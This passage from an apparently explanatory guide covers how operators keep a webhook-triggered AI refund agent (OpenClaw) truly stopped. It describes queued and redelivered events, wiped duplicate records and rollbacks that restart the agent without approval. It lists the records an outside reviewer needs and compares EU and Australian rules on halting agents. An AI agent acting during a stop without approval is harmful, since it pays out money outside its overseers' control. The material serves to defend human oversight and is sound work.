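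OpenClaw's startup summary also counts "parked" conversations, which are waiting for something else to finish, such as a helper's task. OpenClaw makes no model request for them at startup, but they can start work later without a new webhook. If the count is above zero, the operators have to find out what each conversation is waiting for. OpenClaw logs one line for each, with the agent, the conversation and the reason "yield-waiting".

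### Typical failures and how they show

A forgotten redelivery script produces bursts of events at regular times. In the refund agent's case, a burst comes at 12:40 on Monday and another at 18:40 if the receiver keeps rejecting the events. GitHub's delivery list shows redeliveries that no operator requested.

If the shop has a second subscription to the same events, runs will still start after the operators disable the endpoint they know about. Stripe requires separate endpoints for snapshot and thin events, so a shop moving from one format to the other may have both for a while. A company with several Stripe accounts can also group them into an organisation and register a destination there for events from all of them, so the operators should check the organisation's destinations as well as the account's own. In a test environment, a developer may also be running `stripe listen`, which forwards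 events to a program on the developer's own computer without a registered address.

A system may appear to stay stopped only because its webhook subscription was deleted and it no longer receives events. In that case, the sender's list of delivery attempts is empty, whereas a working subscription to a receiver that is down produces failed attempts. New test events sent after the approved restart can confirm the problem, because they have no effect if the subscription is deleted.

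It is harder to detect that a restart has wiped the duplicate record, because the receiver holds any event from before the restart time without checking the record, so the age test can hide the fault. To test the record, the tester approves a restart, lets the agent handle a new event, restarts the receiver and sends the same event again. The test fails if the agent runs again for the same event ID. Comparing the number of IDs in the record just before and just after a restart can reveal the loss earlier. If the number drops from 5,000 to zero, the receiver probably kept the record only in memory.

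### Records for an outside reviewer

A reviewer who has only the agent's own log can't tell a quiet weekend from one in which logging failed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents where they can't write to the logs, and checking agents' reports against several independent monitoring systems. They also want a person to approve any request to delete logs. For the refund agent, a reviewer would need:

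- the stop time and restart time, who set them, and the procedure the operators followed
- each sender's list of subscriptions, with addresses and status, at both times
- each sender's delivery records for the stop and the watch
- every start and stop of a receiver or agent program, including spare copies
- queue and dead-letter depths, taken at regular intervals
- the held events, with what became of each one
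- the model provider's usage records and the payment company's list of refunds

The last two come from other companies, so a fault in the shop's logging doesn't affect them. With these records, the reviewer can check that no model request or refund falls between the stop time and the restart time. Every later run should trace back to an event created after the restart or to an old event that the operators released on purpose; otherwise, the run started without approval.

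GitHub lists only the last three days of deliveries, so a reviewer who arrives on Friday can't see what happened on Monday morning. The operators should export the delivery lists when the watch ends.

Screenshots of conversations aren't enough to show whether a system stayed stopped. When OpenClaw resumes an interrupted run, it hides the instruction to continue from its chat view but keeps it in the transcript, so a screenshot shows only the agent writing again. OpenClaw also keeps its last ten crash records, with start times, and shows them in `openclaw gateway status`. A record of a run that began on Saturday would prove that a person or a standby system ran the program during the stop. Not finding one proves little, because a clean shutdown leaves no crash record.

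### What published rules ask of a stop

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets human overseers halt them "in a safe state" and disregard or reverse their output. Both duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

Neither duty is in force yet. The Act was amended in July 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. The law firm Steptoe explains that the amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 14. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated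 products. The refund agent probably falls into neither group. The only harmonised standard that had appeared by October 2026 was on quality management, so providers have no official technical definition of a safe state to test against.

Official guidance on agents is more specific, but it does not legally bind a private shop. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask for a way to interrupt an agent during a task, defaults that make an agent stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain, and tested incident procedures. They also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and paying out money hardly fits that description.

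Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology standards for the federal government, has added a section on agents to its AI standard. The agency says authorised staff must be able to pause or stop a system (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026). The design part of the standard asks government bodies to set minimum technical requirements for kill switches. In its *Introduction*, the agency warns that failing to decommission agents securely and promptly can lead to "lingering access" and "unintended agent activity". The refund agent's activity on Monday fits that description.

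Article 14, the six agencies' guidance and the Australian introduction do not mention queued triggers, events that wait during a stop and can restart the system afterwards. The six agencies define a trigger as a condition on which an agent acts, but their advice on interruption concerns tasks already in progress.

Two of the recommended measures could mislead someone preparing for a stop. The first is the six agencies' request that developers check that messages are fresh before using them. Stripe's five-minute limit is such a check, but a retry of a three-day-old event passes it. The second is rollback to the last known safe state, which the Australian standard recommends. If the shop restores a backup from Friday at noon, the record of handled events will lack everything from that afternoon. The restored settings may also contain the restart time from a stop months earlier, and the receiver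 would then accept the whole weekend's events. The shop should store the record and the restart time where a rollback won't overwrite them, and include a rollback in at least one drill.
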